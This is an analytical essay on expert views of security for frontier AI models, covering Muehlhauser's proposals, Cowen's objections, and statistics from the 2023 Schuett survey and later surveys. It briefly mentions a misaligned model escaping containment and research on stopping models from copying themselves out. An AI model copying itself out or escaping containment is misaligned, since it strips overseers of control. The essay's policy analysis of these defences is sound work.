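| 3–6. Chip tracking, model licences, security requirements, testing | Include the security rule and the licensing behind it | Possibly acceptable, depending on how strict and who decides |
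| 7–10. Safety research, security research, antitrust exemption, incident reports | Include funding and cooperation on security | No specific reply |
| 11. Liability for harm | Makes companies pay for negligent security | Opposed |
| 12. Rapid shutdown of large clusters | Little | No specific reply |

An API (application programming interface) lets customers send questions to a model over the internet without having its weights. Muehlhauser wanted some limits on API access because that access makes distillation possible. Cowen asked whose access Muehlhauser meant, and whether he wanted to ban all open-source models and drive that work underground.

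Cowen was harshest about the chip features Muehlhauser had suggested, which could monitor a chip's activity without revealing secrets, limit its use or shut it down remotely in an emergency. He thought this sounded like "a complete surveillance society", at least for computers, and wondered whether he could still bring in a computer from Mexico. He expected the proposal to push activity underground and damage the reputation of effective altruism, and he complained that nobody had modelled the fears behind it.

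Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* later defended another plan against a similar worry. That plan mainly covered specialised AI chips such as the H100, which costs $40,000, so a cheaper phone or laptop could not contain one. Muehlhauser's proposal was also limited to cutting-edge chips. That limit deals with the worry about the computer from Mexico, but it does not settle whether a government should be able to switch off other people's data centres.

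Cowen objected to making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable for the harm the technology does. He also asked whether Muehlhauser was a "closet accelerationist", since he proposed so many regulations but left the government's subsidies for AI alone. Cowen joked that if the danger was so great, the country might as well keep out Canadians, who are known for their work on AI. Muehlhauser had partly addressed this in a footnote. A year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for chip factories and AI research, but he now weakly expected them to do more harm than good, because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner. He was unsure about skilled immigration.

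Cowen's reply is some evidence that security attracted little opposition. He was a hostile reader with all twelve ideas to respond to, and he did not object to the security requirement in particular. But he did not endorse it either. He grouped it with licensing and gave all four ideas in that group the same conditional answer. Muehlhauser's phrase "extra-stringent" could not have reassured him, since it sets no standard and does not specify who would apply one.

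The three measures Cowen did oppose would all have helped keep models from people who shouldn't have them. Limits on API access make models harder to copy, chip features help with enforcement, and liability makes careless companies pay. Someone who wants to protect AI models from theft could agree with him about all three.

Cowen hoped the chip proposal would fail, but the US Congress was considering a version of it in 2026. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the Chip Security Act as an attempt to stop the illegal diversion of American chips to foreign adversaries, especially China. According to ChinaTalk, the US Commerce Department also used an export-control letter in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to an Anthropic model, including through its API.

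### Two other lists from 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published its own list on 12 April 2023, five days before Muehlhauser's. It had just organised an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments for at least six months. The institute's list, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), gave governments seven recommendations for that period. The fifth was to prevent and track leaks of AI models.

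The institute cited the leak of LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta shared the model's weights with researchers who applied for access, and within a week of the announcement users had posted them on several websites. By mid-April Meta still did not know who had leaked them. The institute concluded that companies may lack the incentive to protect their models and that their defences often fall short.

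The institute's reasoning so far resembles Muehlhauser's, but it wanted governments to respond differently, by requiring companies to watermark their models. A developer can hide a mark in the weights themselves, or train the model to respond in a distinctive way to certain inputs. If each recipient's copy carries a different mark, the developer can tell whose copy has leaked and take that person to court.

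Watermarking suits a leak like LLaMA's, which probably came from someone with legitimate access, so better defences around Meta's own computers would have made little difference. It would be much less effective against a foreign intelligence service, which does not expect to face an American court. The institute's recommendation on leaks did not include guarded buildings, background checks or a minimum standard of cyber defence. A count of the lists that mention security would include both this one and Muehlhauser's, although their specific requests hardly overlap.

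The institute's other recommendations did little to address this gap. It asked for much more public money for safety research, but the fields it listed were alignment, robustness and the ability to explain a model's behaviour, and it left out protection against theft. It also wanted developers of general-purpose AI to be strictly liable for harm, meaning they would have to pay even if they had been careful. A court would then not have to judge whether a company's security was negligent. But the institute did not say whether a developer would have to pay for what a thief did with its model.

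The institute said, without giving figures, that its recommendations largely reflected a broader consensus among AI policy experts. Five days later Muehlhauser, who also gave no figures, wrote that many experts opposed each of his ideas, several of which were similar to the institute's.

Security has an odd place in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Its authors based their case for regulation on three problems: models can have unexpected dangerous abilities, it is hard to stop people from misusing a released model, and powerful models can spread quickly. Theft is one of the ways in which models spread, along with open release and imitation by other developers. Yet none of the four safety standards at the centre of the proposal is about security. They cover:

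1. assessing a model's risks;
2. letting outside experts examine it;
3. deciding on that basis whether and how to release it;
4. monitoring it after release.

"State-of-the-art security measures" appear after the four main standards, as the last of five additional practices. This placement probably reflects which models need such measures more than how important the authors thought they were. The authors considered the main standards suitable for many current models and kept the additional practices for future models that might be much more dangerous. The additional practices also include state-of-the-art alignment techniques, and few people in this field would call alignment a minor concern.

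Security becomes more important as models become more dangerous. If tests showed that a model posed severe risks that its developer could not reliably control, the white paper recommended withholding it from release, protecting it from theft and considering deleting it. Most of the other safeguards concern how people use a released model, so they would do little for an unreleased one.

The two lists and Muehlhauser's are not fully independent. Anderljung and colleagues thanked both Muehlhauser and Karnofsky for feedback. Anderljung and Jonas Schuett, who both worked on the white paper, also co-wrote *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), the full report on the survey of 51 experts. The white paper cites that survey's results to support risk assessments, outside scrutiny and monitoring, but it cites no survey figure for its line on security measures.

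## What the 2023 expert survey found about security

The lists record what a few authors wanted, while a spring 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues covered 51 experts. It asked whether they agreed with 50 statements about safety practices, nine of them about security. A large majority agreed with each of the nine. But most experts also agreed with nearly all the other statements, and their support was strongest for testing models before release.

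### Who answered

Seven researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, conducted the survey. They invited 92 experts and received 51 responses, a rate of 55.4%. The survey opened on 26 April 2023, nine days after Muehlhauser published his twelve ideas, and closed on 8 May.

Schuett and colleagues used a non-random sample. They picked sectors first, then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and finally added some experts from elsewhere. They judged expertise by publications and jobs, and considered who was likely to be available and willing. They acknowledged that the sample probably leaned towards people they knew. They selected for knowledge of AI safety and governance, so the answers mostly reflect the views of people who ask for security rather than of engineers who provide it.

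Twenty-five respondents worked at AI companies, 13 at universities and 13 at think tanks or other nonprofits. People could name more than one sector. Nobody reported working in government.

Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named. Of the 12 who gave an AI company as their employer, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic. About half of the company respondents stayed anonymous, so the full group may have been more varied, but the survey's company responses may largely reflect opinion at Google DeepMind.

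Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Matheny, all familiar from the lists, took part in the survey. Lennart Heim, who had made the case for security with Jeffrey Ladish in 2022, co-wrote it, and Ladish gave suggestions. So although the survey reached many more people than the lists did, they were not an independent group.

### What they had to do

Every statement in the survey had the form "AGI labs should do X." The term "AGI labs" meant companies that say they want to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also covered Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research. The statements came from practices that companies already followed or planned, from the literature and from conversations with experts.

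Respondents chose one of five answers, which the authors scored from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree", with 0 for "neither agree nor disagree". They could also answer "I don't know". The mean agreement is the average score of those who gave one of the five answers. For the statement on military-grade security, two people strongly disagreed, one somewhat disagreed, two were neutral, 15 somewhat agreed, 30 strongly agreed and one did not know. The mean is therefore

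(2 × (−2) + 1 × (−1) + 2 × 0 + 15 × 1 + 30 × 2) ÷ 50 = 70 ÷ 50 = 1.40.

The median respondent finished in 11 minutes. Someone who answered all 50 statements in that time spent about 13 seconds on each, which is enough for a first reaction but not for working out how much money and effort a practice would take.

Thirty statements were compulsory and 20 were optional. Each optional statement drew between 36 and 39 answers. Six of the nine security statements were optional, including the two with the highest agreement, so the percentages for those six describe about three-quarters of the sample. Of the 38 people who answered the statement on espionage, 37 agreed with it. If none of the 13 who skipped it would have agreed, agreement across the whole sample would be 37 of 51, or 73%. This is unlikely, because about the same number of people skipped each optional statement, and most of them probably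 skipped the whole optional part.

The authors also held an online workshop on 5 May, while the survey was still open. They invited the same 92 people to discuss how companies could adopt such practices. Twenty-one attended, and the authors reminded them to fill in the survey. Some respondents may therefore have answered after discussing the subject with the authors and each other.

### The nine security statements

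Schuett and colleagues grouped six of the statements under information security and discussed the other three, on background checks, model containment and the tracking of weights, elsewhere. All nine belong together if information security includes measures that concern staff and physical barriers. In the table, the share who agreed combines "somewhat" and "strongly", and its denominator includes people who answered "I don't know". The mean excludes those people.

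| Practice | What companies should do (shortened) | Answers | Agreed | "I don't know" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response plan | Have a plan for responding to security incidents such as cyberattacks | 39 | 97.4% | 0% | 1.74 |
| Protection against espionage | Take "adequate measures" against state-sponsored or industrial espionage | 38 | 97.4% | 0% | 1.63 |
| Sharing security information | Tell each other about threats and security incidents | 38 | 92.1% | 2.6% | 1.49 |
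| Security standards | Comply with information security standards, tailored to AGI | 51 | 78.4% | 13.7% | 1.48 |
| Dual control | Have at least two people make each critical decision about a model | 38 | 84.2% | 7.9% | 1.43 |
| Military-grade security | Match security to what the models can do, and eventually equal or surpass intelligence agencies | 51 | 88.2% | 2.0% | 1.40 |
| Background checks | Check directors, senior executives and key employees rigorously before appointing them | 38 | 81.6% | 5.3% | 1.33 |
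| Model containment | Contain sufficiently dangerous models, for example by cutting them off from networks | 51 | 80.4% | 5.9% | 1.33 |
| Tracking weights | Have a system meant to track every copy of a powerful model's weights | 39 | 76.9% | 7.7% | 1.31 |

The statement on military-grade security comes closest to the strategists' request for nation-state-level security, since it gives defence against nation states as an example. It is also the only one of the nine that sets a demanding level of protection. Fewer people strongly agreed with it (59%) than with the statement on espionage (71%), which asks only for "adequate measures" and leaves readers to decide what is adequate. Still, 45 of 51 people agreed that companies' security should eventually match that of intelligence agencies.

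The word "eventually" makes this easier to accept. The statement gives no date and ties security to the abilities of a company's models, so someone who thought ordinary corporate security was enough for the models of 2023 could strongly agree with it. Schuett and colleagues wrote that some respondents may have read the statements as demands for immediate action and others as demands for when AGI is close. They also suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement throughout the survey, but considered this "a feature, not a bug", because broad support could be a starting point for working out the details.

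Seven of the 50 statements drew no disagreement, and the only one of these about security was the statement on sharing security information. Sharing might still be difficult. Workshop participants listed antitrust law among the obstacles to practices that require companies to cooperate, and Muehlhauser's ninth idea was an antitrust exemption meant to remove it.

A later survey also found strong support for a measure that included sharing security information. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked 76 experts whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk, including disruptions to critical sectors and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Between 70% and 91%, depending on the risk, agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and no other measure did better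 overall. Because the survey combined the two, it is hard to know how much of the support was for sharing security information.

The statement about tracking weights has the lowest mean of the nine. This is surprising, because strategists were worried mainly about the theft of weights and this is the only security statement that mentions weights. The low score reflects hesitation more than opposition, since only one of 39 people disagreed, while five were neutral and three did not know. Perhaps they were unsure what such a system would involve or whether it could work, but the survey did not collect reasons.

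Model containment, such as keeping a model on a computer with no connection to the outside world, helps prevent both theft of the model and escape by a misaligned one. Respondents may have agreed with the statement for either reason.

### Security beside the other 41 statements

Security was slightly more popular than the typical practice in the survey, by a margin that depends on which statements count as security. Across all 50 statements, an average of 85.2% of respondents agreed and the mean score was 1.39. The averages were 86.3% and 1.46 for the nine security statements, and 89.6% and 1.53 for the six that the authors classed as information security.

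The most popular practices were ways to find out whether a model is dangerous and to limit what people can do with it. "Red teaming" in the table below means having outsiders attack a model or try to make it misbehave.

| Practice | Agreed | Strongly agreed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 98.0% | 92.2% | 1.90 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 98.0% | 86.3% | 1.88 |
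| Third-party model audits | 98.0% | 84.3% | 1.80 |
| Safety restrictions on use | 98.0% | 82.4% | 1.80 |
| External red teaming | 98.0% | 82.4% | 1.76 |
| Incident response plan | 97.4% | 79.5% | 1.74 |
| Protection against espionage | 97.4% | 71.1% | 1.63 |
| Military-grade security | 88.2% | 58.8% | 1.40 |
| *Average of all 50 statements* | 85.2% | 55.2% | 1.39 |
| Notifying other AI companies before deployment | 42.1% | 10.5% | 0.44 |

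All but one person agreed with each of these practices: 50 of 51 for the first five, 38 of 39 for incident response plans and 37 of 38 for protection against espionage. The difference between 98.0% and 97.4% therefore isn't meaningful. The practices differ in how many people agreed strongly. Almost everyone strongly supported risk assessments, but more than a quarter of those who supported protection against espionage supported it only somewhat.

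The security statements rank 8th, 15th, 20th, 21st, 23rd, 25th, 32nd, 33rd and 35th by mean agreement. This ranking shows how strongly respondents endorsed each practice, not how they would have prioritized them.

Respondents rarely opposed any of the safety practices in the survey, so the lack of opposition was not specific to security. They disagreed in 15 of 383 answers to the nine security statements (3.9%) and in 88 of 1,902 answers to the other 41 statements (4.6%).

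Respondents disagreed more about some measures closely related to security. Seven of 51 rejected the statement that companies should not openly release powerful models unless they can show that doing so is safe enough, while only one of 38 rejected protection against espionage. Some respondents evidently wanted companies to be able to prevent theft but did not want them to keep their models closed.

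Five of 51 respondents opposed registering large training runs with a government, and the statement's mean agreement score was only 1.06. A licensing system like the one Muehlhauser proposed would need a register of this kind, so respondents supported security more than they supported the means of enforcing it. Similarly, 92% wanted companies to share information about attacks with each other, but only 42% wanted them to warn each other before deploying powerful models.

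When asked which practices were missing from the survey, respondents suggested 50 more. Only one was directly about information security, a suggestion that companies simulate cyberattacks on their own systems. The nine statements may already have covered what respondents wanted in this area, or respondents may have been thinking about other subjects.

### Security standards and the people who did not know

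By one measure, security standards did badly. Only 78.4% agreed that companies should comply with them, well below the average of 85.2%. Yet the mean of 1.48 is above the average of 1.39. Seven people answered "I don't know", which lowers the percentage but leaves the mean unchanged. With and without them, the share who agreed is

40 ÷ 51 = 78.4%

and

40 ÷ 44 = 90.9%.

A fair comparison requires removing the "don't knows" from every other statement too, which raises the average to about 89%. With them removed throughout, security standards go from seven percentage points below average to two above.

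The first figure shows how many of these experts were ready to endorse security standards, and the second shows what those with an opinion thought. The second is more useful for judging whether the standards were controversial, because experts who said they didn't know were not opposing them.

The wording probably caused much of the uncertainty. The statement gave ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework as examples, and a specialist in AI governance may not know either well enough to say whether it suits an AI company. Schuett and colleagues later thought the examples might have been too specific.

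The paper notes the same problem of unfamiliar names with a statement on enterprise risk management, which means managing all of an organisation's risks within one system. That statement also named two frameworks, and 25.5% of respondents did not know what to answer. Excluding those respondents raises agreement from 56.9% to 76.3%, still far below the average. Unfamiliar names can explain why people did not answer, but not why those who did answer supported security standards so much more than enterprise risk management.

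Excluding "don't know" answers also raises agreement on dual control, from 84.2% to 91.4%. The three lowest security statements still fall below the average, with agreement of 86.1% for background checks, 85.4% for model containment and 83.3% for tracking weights.

### How firm is the score for military-grade security?

Fifty people gave the statement on military-grade security a score, and a different fifty would have produced a somewhat different mean. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is the spread of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of people. Here it is 0.14. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

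1.40 ± 1.96 × 0.14 = 1.40 ± 0.27,

or from 1.13 to 1.67.

Even the lower end is above 1, the score for "somewhat agree", so the agreement is real, but the statement's place among the 50 is very uncertain. If the other means stayed the same, a score of 1.67 would put military-grade security 13th and a score of 1.13 would put it 42nd. Its actual place, 25th, and the small differences between its score and those of dual control and security standards therefore mean little.

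The gap between military-grade security and the top-ranked item, pre-deployment risk assessment, is better supported. Risk assessment has a mean of 1.90 with a standard error of 0.05, which gives an interval from 1.80 to 2.00, far from overlapping with the interval for military-grade security.

The interval calculation treats the respondents as a random sample from a large population. They were not a random sample, and the 50 who gave a score were more than half of the 92 experts invited. If the aim is only to estimate the mean score among those 92, and the respondents were typical of them, the interval shrinks to about 1.22 to 1.58. If people who care more about safety were more likely to reply, the true mean is lower than the survey's mean, by an amount that can't be calculated.

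### Company employees and everyone else

People at AI companies would have to live with these measures, so their answers are of special interest. Schuett and colleagues compared the 25 company respondents with 22 others from universities and civil society. The means for the security statements were:

| Practice | Company respondents | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response plan | 1.77 | 1.86 |
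| Protection against espionage | 1.68 | 1.62 |
| Sharing security information | 1.55 | 1.46 |
| Security standards | 1.27 | 1.79 |
| Dual control | 1.70 | 1.33 |
| Military-grade security | 1.28 | 1.59 |
| Background checks | 1.62 | 1.17 |
| Model containment | 1.25 | 1.41 |
| Tracking weights | 1.35 | 1.38 |

Company respondents supported security standards and military-grade security less than other respondents did, and dual control and background checks more. Schuett and colleagues found no significant difference between sectors on any single statement, and the numbers are too small to conclude that companies prefer measures they can run themselves to benchmarks set by others.

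A rough check also finds that neither gap is statistically significant. The gap for military-grade security is 0.31, about 1.1 times its standard error, and the gap for security standards is 0.52, about 1.6 times. A single comparison normally has to reach 1.96. The survey's analysis used an even stricter threshold because it made so many comparisons. Among 50 tests, two or three would be expected to pass the ordinary threshold by chance even if the sectors did not differ.

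A small sample can hide real differences as well as produce false ones, and the paper warns that its tests might lack sensitivity. But the published figures are enough to work out where these two gaps came from. Three people disagreed with military-grade security, two of them strongly. Three people strongly disagreed with security standards, more than for any other statement in the survey. The sector means and standard errors are consistent with these responses only if all of the objectors worked at AI companies.

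Without the three objectors, the company employees' mean for military-grade security would be 1.68, slightly above the 1.59 for everyone else. Their mean for security standards would be 1.79, the same as for everyone else. Nearly all company employees therefore supported strict security about as firmly as outsiders did, and a few rejected it.

The figures do not show whether the same people objected to both statements, or why. The three may have had a better idea than others of what such measures would cost. But a company respondent also gave the only negative answer on external red teaming, which the other 50 people endorsed. One person may have opposed demands of this kind in general, or misread the scale.

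Schuett and colleagues also reported that company respondents agreed more than others across the whole survey, with a mean of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. They called these differences significant. If so, company respondents' lower scores for military-grade security and security standards would be exceptions to the general pattern.

However, the overall result does not fit the paper's own figures for individual statements. Averaged over all 50, these give 1.42 for company respondents and 1.39 for everyone else, which is almost the same. One of the published test results also cannot be right. The test compares every company rating with every civil society rating and counts how often the company rating is higher, with ties counting as half. Even if all 25 company respondents and all 13 from civil society had rated every statement, there would be only 1,250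 × 650 = 812,500 pairs, fewer than the reported count of 1,106,715.

It is safer to rely on the figures for individual statements. Over the nine security statements, company respondents average 1.50 and everyone else 1.51.

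## Whether agreement amounted to priority

Nearly everyone who answered the 2023 survey agreed with its security statements, but that does not by itself show that security was one of the field's top priorities. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a later study of research priorities, nonetheless described the 2023 survey as an effort to identify "high-priority policy interventions". Schuett and colleagues, who conducted the 2023 survey, also suggested that American regulators and legislators could use the results to prioritise between policies.

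That conclusion needs more than agreement. It also assumes that:

- the experts would still have agreed if the statements had mentioned costs and dates;
- they would have kept security if they had had to give up another practice for it;
- the survey and the strategists' lists are separate pieces of evidence.

### What the statements left out

None of the 50 statements mentioned a cost. A respondent could support security as good as an intelligence agency's without considering how long it might delay research or how many engineers it would take away from other work. How much this matters depends on what people would have been willing to pay. Suppose that the 45 experts who agreed with military-grade security fall into three groups of 15. One group would accept no delay to a company's research, another would accept up to three months, and the last would accept up to a year. With no cost mentioned,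 support is

45 ÷ 51 = 88%.

If the statement had mentioned a delay of two months, support would have been

30 ÷ 51 = 59%,

and with a delay of six months it would have been

15 ÷ 51 = 29%.

The three groups are invented, and the experts may have been willing to pay much more or much less.

Participants in the workshop that accompanied the survey said one obstacle was that companies might give up profit for safety only if their competitors did the same. Every survey statement was about what "AGI labs", in the plural, should do, so an employee could have wanted strict security for the whole industry and still opposed it for one company acting alone.

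The survey offers some evidence that respondents favored general aims over particular ways of achieving them. The statement that companies should put safety restrictions on powerful models had a mean agreement of 1.80. Three statements about specific release practices (releasing models in stages, offering them only through an API and not publishing their weights unless this is shown to be safe) had means between 1.2 and 1.3. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the specific statements had less support because the right way to release a model depends on circumstances that the statements left out. The security statements follow a similar pattern, with more support for "adequate measures" against espionage than for a system for tracking copies of the weights.

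Schuett and colleagues replied that the abstract wording was "a feature, not a bug", which makes sense given the survey's purpose. They described a simple path to legislation in which companies experiment with different safety practices, best practices emerge, standards bodies draw on them, and legislators eventually write the standards into law. The survey was mainly an attempt to help best practices emerge, and for that it is useful to know which ideas hardly anyone rejects. But they left open the "why", "how" and "when" of each practice, and an executive or funder deciding what to do first needs to know all three.

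Respondents could endorse as many practices as they liked. At the survey's average rates of agreement, a typical person who rated all 50 statements would have agreed with about 43 of them, 28 of those strongly, so strong agreement alone does not show that a practice was a top priority. The scale also stopped at "strongly agree", so someone who strongly supported both outside audits and a plan for responding to cyberattacks would have given them the same score, even if they considered the audits ten times as valuable.

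When Schuett and colleagues advised companies on how to use the results, they called outside audits of models, tests for dangerous capabilities, and risk management particularly noteworthy. None of these three areas is a security measure, and neither are any of the five practices highlighted in their summary. This is only weak evidence that they considered security less urgent. They chose the three areas partly because companies had already announced plans or begun work in them, and the five practices were the ones with the highest mean agreement.

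Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons, so the survey cannot show why so few objected to security. One expert may have endorsed protection against espionage out of fear that a foreign government would steal a dangerous model. Another may have thought that any company with valuable secrets should guard them, or that the measure could do no harm. The first might well put security ahead of audits and the second probably would not, but both would have given the same answer. When Schuett and colleagues discussed motives, they were guessing, as when they suggested that support for registering large training runs was modest because the statement did not specify which government body would keep the register.

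### Shared authors and respondents

Joslyn Barnhart, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* and answered the survey, also connected it with other calls for security, as Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Heim did. The surveys were connected to each other through Michael Aird, who had helped run Rethink Priorities' survey a few months earlier and whom Schuett and colleagues thanked for his suggestions.

These few people cannot have produced the high level of agreement. Suppose that Karnofsky, Muehlhauser, Barnhart and Matheny all strongly agreed with military-grade security. Without them, 41 of 47 respondents would have agreed instead of 45 of 51, which is 87% instead of 88%. The mean would have fallen from 1.40 to

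(70 − 4 × 2) ÷ (50 − 4) = 62 ÷ 46 = 1.35.

The overlap matters more to someone who counts the lists and the survey as separate evidence. People who read the same posts and go to the same meetings may also make the same mistakes. Statisticians can express this as an effective sample size. If the errors of any two people in a group of n have a correlation of ρ, the group's average is only as informative as the average of

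n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent people. For 51 experts and a correlation of just 0.1, this is

51 ÷ (1 + 50 × 0.1) = 8.5.

The correlation here is invented, but the example shows that even a little shared error can make a large group much less informative.

This discount applies to the question of whether strong security would make AI safer. It matters much less to the question of what strategists believed in 2023, because people still hold the opinions they pick up from colleagues. Schuett and colleagues argued that their 92 invitees included many of the leading experts in a relatively small field, so the survey is good evidence of what the field endorsed. It is much weaker evidence of what other specialists would have said, and Schuett and colleagues suggested that later surveys also include safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

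### Asking about money and people

Half a year earlier, Rethink Priorities had come closer to asking about priority. It asked 107 respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals. A question about funding at least reminds people that resources are limited. But the survey's announcement mentions no fixed budget shared among the goals, so respondents could apparently have favoured funding all 53.

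Respondents also described their "theory of victory", the main plan by which they thought humanity could develop transformative AI and get lasting good outcomes. These answers could show whether a respondent saw security as central to the plan or as one useful measure among many.

The announcement, which Rethink Priorities posted on 17 March 2023, gives no results for any goal, including information security. Readers could request a summary of the results but had to follow a policy on sharing them. Aird later stopped requiring readers to request access, partly because he had changed his mind about the risks and benefits, but the sharing policy still applied.

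Aird said in a 2023 episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, that the AI risk specialists he had surveyed put the chance of transformative AI by roughly 2042 at 50%. An expert with that forecast could agree that AI companies would eventually need to keep out intelligence agencies, but see no reason to fund that first in 2023.

The word "security" can also mislead. In the episode, the hosts gave more government spending on security features in AI chips as an example of an intermediate goal. Such features might help a government check what a data centre is doing, as Muehlhauser hoped, without making it any harder to bribe an employee who has access to the weights. A high score for such a goal would not show that people prioritised preventing theft.

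The survey was also soon out of date. Aird commented on Rethink Priorities' post that the survey took place before ChatGPT's release and that readers might notice some odd omissions as a result. Governments became much more interested in AI over the following months, so some goals that had seemed out of reach in October 2022 may have looked realistic by the time Muehlhauser published his list.

The best evidence that security ranked high comes from a small survey about recruitment. Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, sent it to 54 AI safety experts for a meeting called the Meta Coordination Forum 2023, and 19 replied. The survey probably took place before November 2023, since respondents mentioned that month's UK summit as a reason to act quickly.

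One question was about which groups should get more outreach from the AI safety field, taking into account how hard each group was to reach. The organisers asked the 19 respondents to answer "much more" for no more than four groups each, so supporting one group left less room for another. Information security experts came first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and by promising doctoral students in machine learning. Security experts came first outright among respondents who worked on governance, and tied for first with the doctoral students among those who did technical work.

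This fits Karnofsky's view that one more good person might help as much in security as in alignment. But the question was about which people to recruit, and a field can be short of people for work that is not its top priority. Suppose a field needs 100 auditors and has 95, and needs 20 security experts and has 2. It should recruit security experts first because it lacks 18 of them and only 5 auditors, even though it plans to have five times as many people in auditing as in security.

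Respondents also suggested what the field needed, including several governance measures: control over computing power, regulation of audits, concrete policy proposals, a pause or ban on AGI, and a ban on open-source language models. Justen and colleagues' summary of the suggestions does not mention protecting models from theft. The omission proves little, because the suggestions came from a brainstorm and nobody rated anyone else's ideas. But it is what one would expect if these experts wanted more security specialists without seeing security as the main thing to work on.

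The organisers advised readers to treat the answers as the views of AI safety experts whom experienced staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism knew well. They had approached people at Open Philanthropy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Schuett respectively worked. Only 19 people responded, and they answered quickly.

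### Importance and difficulty

In their 2024 survey, Uuk and colleagues also asked experts which combination of measures they preferred. Whether experts left a measure out is better evidence of its priority than whether they agreed it would work. Three measures each appeared in more than 40% of the combinations: outside audits before a model's release, risk assessments before release, and incident reporting together with security information sharing.

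A measure with "security" in its name was among the favourites, but it involved reporting accidents and warning competitors about attacks. A company could do both and still protect its own model weights poorly, so this was not the kind of security strategists had asked for in 2023.

O'Brien and colleagues asked separately about importance and difficulty. They divided technical research on making AI reliable and secure into 105 areas, and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025. For each area, they rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

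- Importance: solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk that AI kills more than 100 people or does over $10 billion of economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of additional funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

Each area's overall score is its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating, with a maximum of 25. Research on securing weights, for example, scored 4.50 × 3.25 = 14.63. Seventy-six areas had enough ratings to be ranked. The table gives the results for six security areas and, for comparison, for tests of whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

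| Research area | Importance (place) | Tractability (place) | Overall place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for help with such weapons | 4.67 (joint 5th) | 4.33 (1st) | 2nd |
| Isolated, confidential computing | 4.57 (joint 7th) | 3.43 (joint 46th) | 23rd |
| Securing weights and encryption keys | 4.50 (joint 11th) | 3.25 (joint 54th) | 31st |
| Data centre security | 4.14 (joint 23rd) | 3.43 (joint 46th) | 34th |
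| Secure supply chains for hardware and software | 4.57 (joint 7th) | 3.00 (joint 63rd) | 41st |
| Controlling access to weights | 4.75 (joint 3rd) | 2.75 (joint 71st) | 44th |
| Stopping models from copying themselves out | 4.00 (joint 30th) | 2.75 (joint 71st) | 58th |

Respondents rated security much higher on importance than on tractability. Controlling access to weights had the largest gap of all 76 areas. They considered it one of the most important problems but doubted that $10 million would achieve much.

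These scores are for research into new technical methods, such as better encryption or hardware that keeps weights secret even from someone with physical access to it. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance, and their areas do not include background checks or staff training. A low tractability score therefore does not mean companies could do little to protect themselves. Karnofsky had thought that a handful of very effective people could greatly improve security, and they could have done so largely with methods that already existed.

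The ranking also compares areas less directly than it appears to. Respondents rated areas within their own expertise, so the four people who rated weight security may not have included the three who rated the weapons tests. Some may have rated their own field generously, but the survey was anonymous, so the authors could not check. With so few ratings, one person could change the order considerably. If one of the four had rated the tractability of weight security one point higher, it would have ranked 22nd, and if one point lower, 42nd. The ranking does not show how security compares with outside audits, which respondents to the 2023 survey favoured, because too few people rated research on auditing.

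Respondents also disagreed more about some kinds of security research than the 2023 survey might suggest. Data centre security drew the third-most disagreement of all the areas. Seven people rated its importance, and the published average and variance fit only either four 5s, two 4s and a 1, or five 5s and two 2s. So one or two of the seven disagreed that solving its problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. In 2023, only one of 38 experts had disagreed that companies should take adequate measures against espionage. Seven people is a small sample and the two statements are very different, but people who all support protection against theft may still disagree about how much a particular kind of research would help.

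O'Brien and colleagues used the results to advise funders, and they recommended security work only for larger projects. For projects costing less than $10 million and lasting up to two years, they recommended independent tests for dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI systems and environments for testing how AI agents interact. For larger projects lasting two to five years, they recommended coordinated work on the security of AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. They thought governments were especially well placed to pay for this work, so a government that followed their advice might well start with security.

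## Why few people objected: the argument premise by premise

Few people objected to strong security in 2022 and 2023. Even Cowen, who attacked several of Muehlhauser's ideas, did not single it out. The survey of 51 experts did not collect reasons, but strategists gave some themselves, mostly in passing. Put together, they make a case that almost anyone could accept the ask:

1. Security helps whatever the main danger from AI turns out to be.
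2. It helps even when it only partly succeeds.
3. Groups that disagree about AI all gain from it, or at least lose nothing.
4. AI companies already want to protect their property.
5. Security is a mature field, with standards and trained people to borrow.

Nobody published the argument in this form. Most of it comes from an interview Karnofsky gave to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, disclosed that Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. Wiblin raised objections but said he agreed with the argument, so tougher criticism has to come from elsewhere.

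### Security helps whatever the main danger is

Karnofsky had spent a lot of time imagining ways the future could go well, and nearly all of them included a part where "no evil person steals the AI weights", according to 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), which reprints some of the interview. He thought this was true whichever risk a listener worried about.

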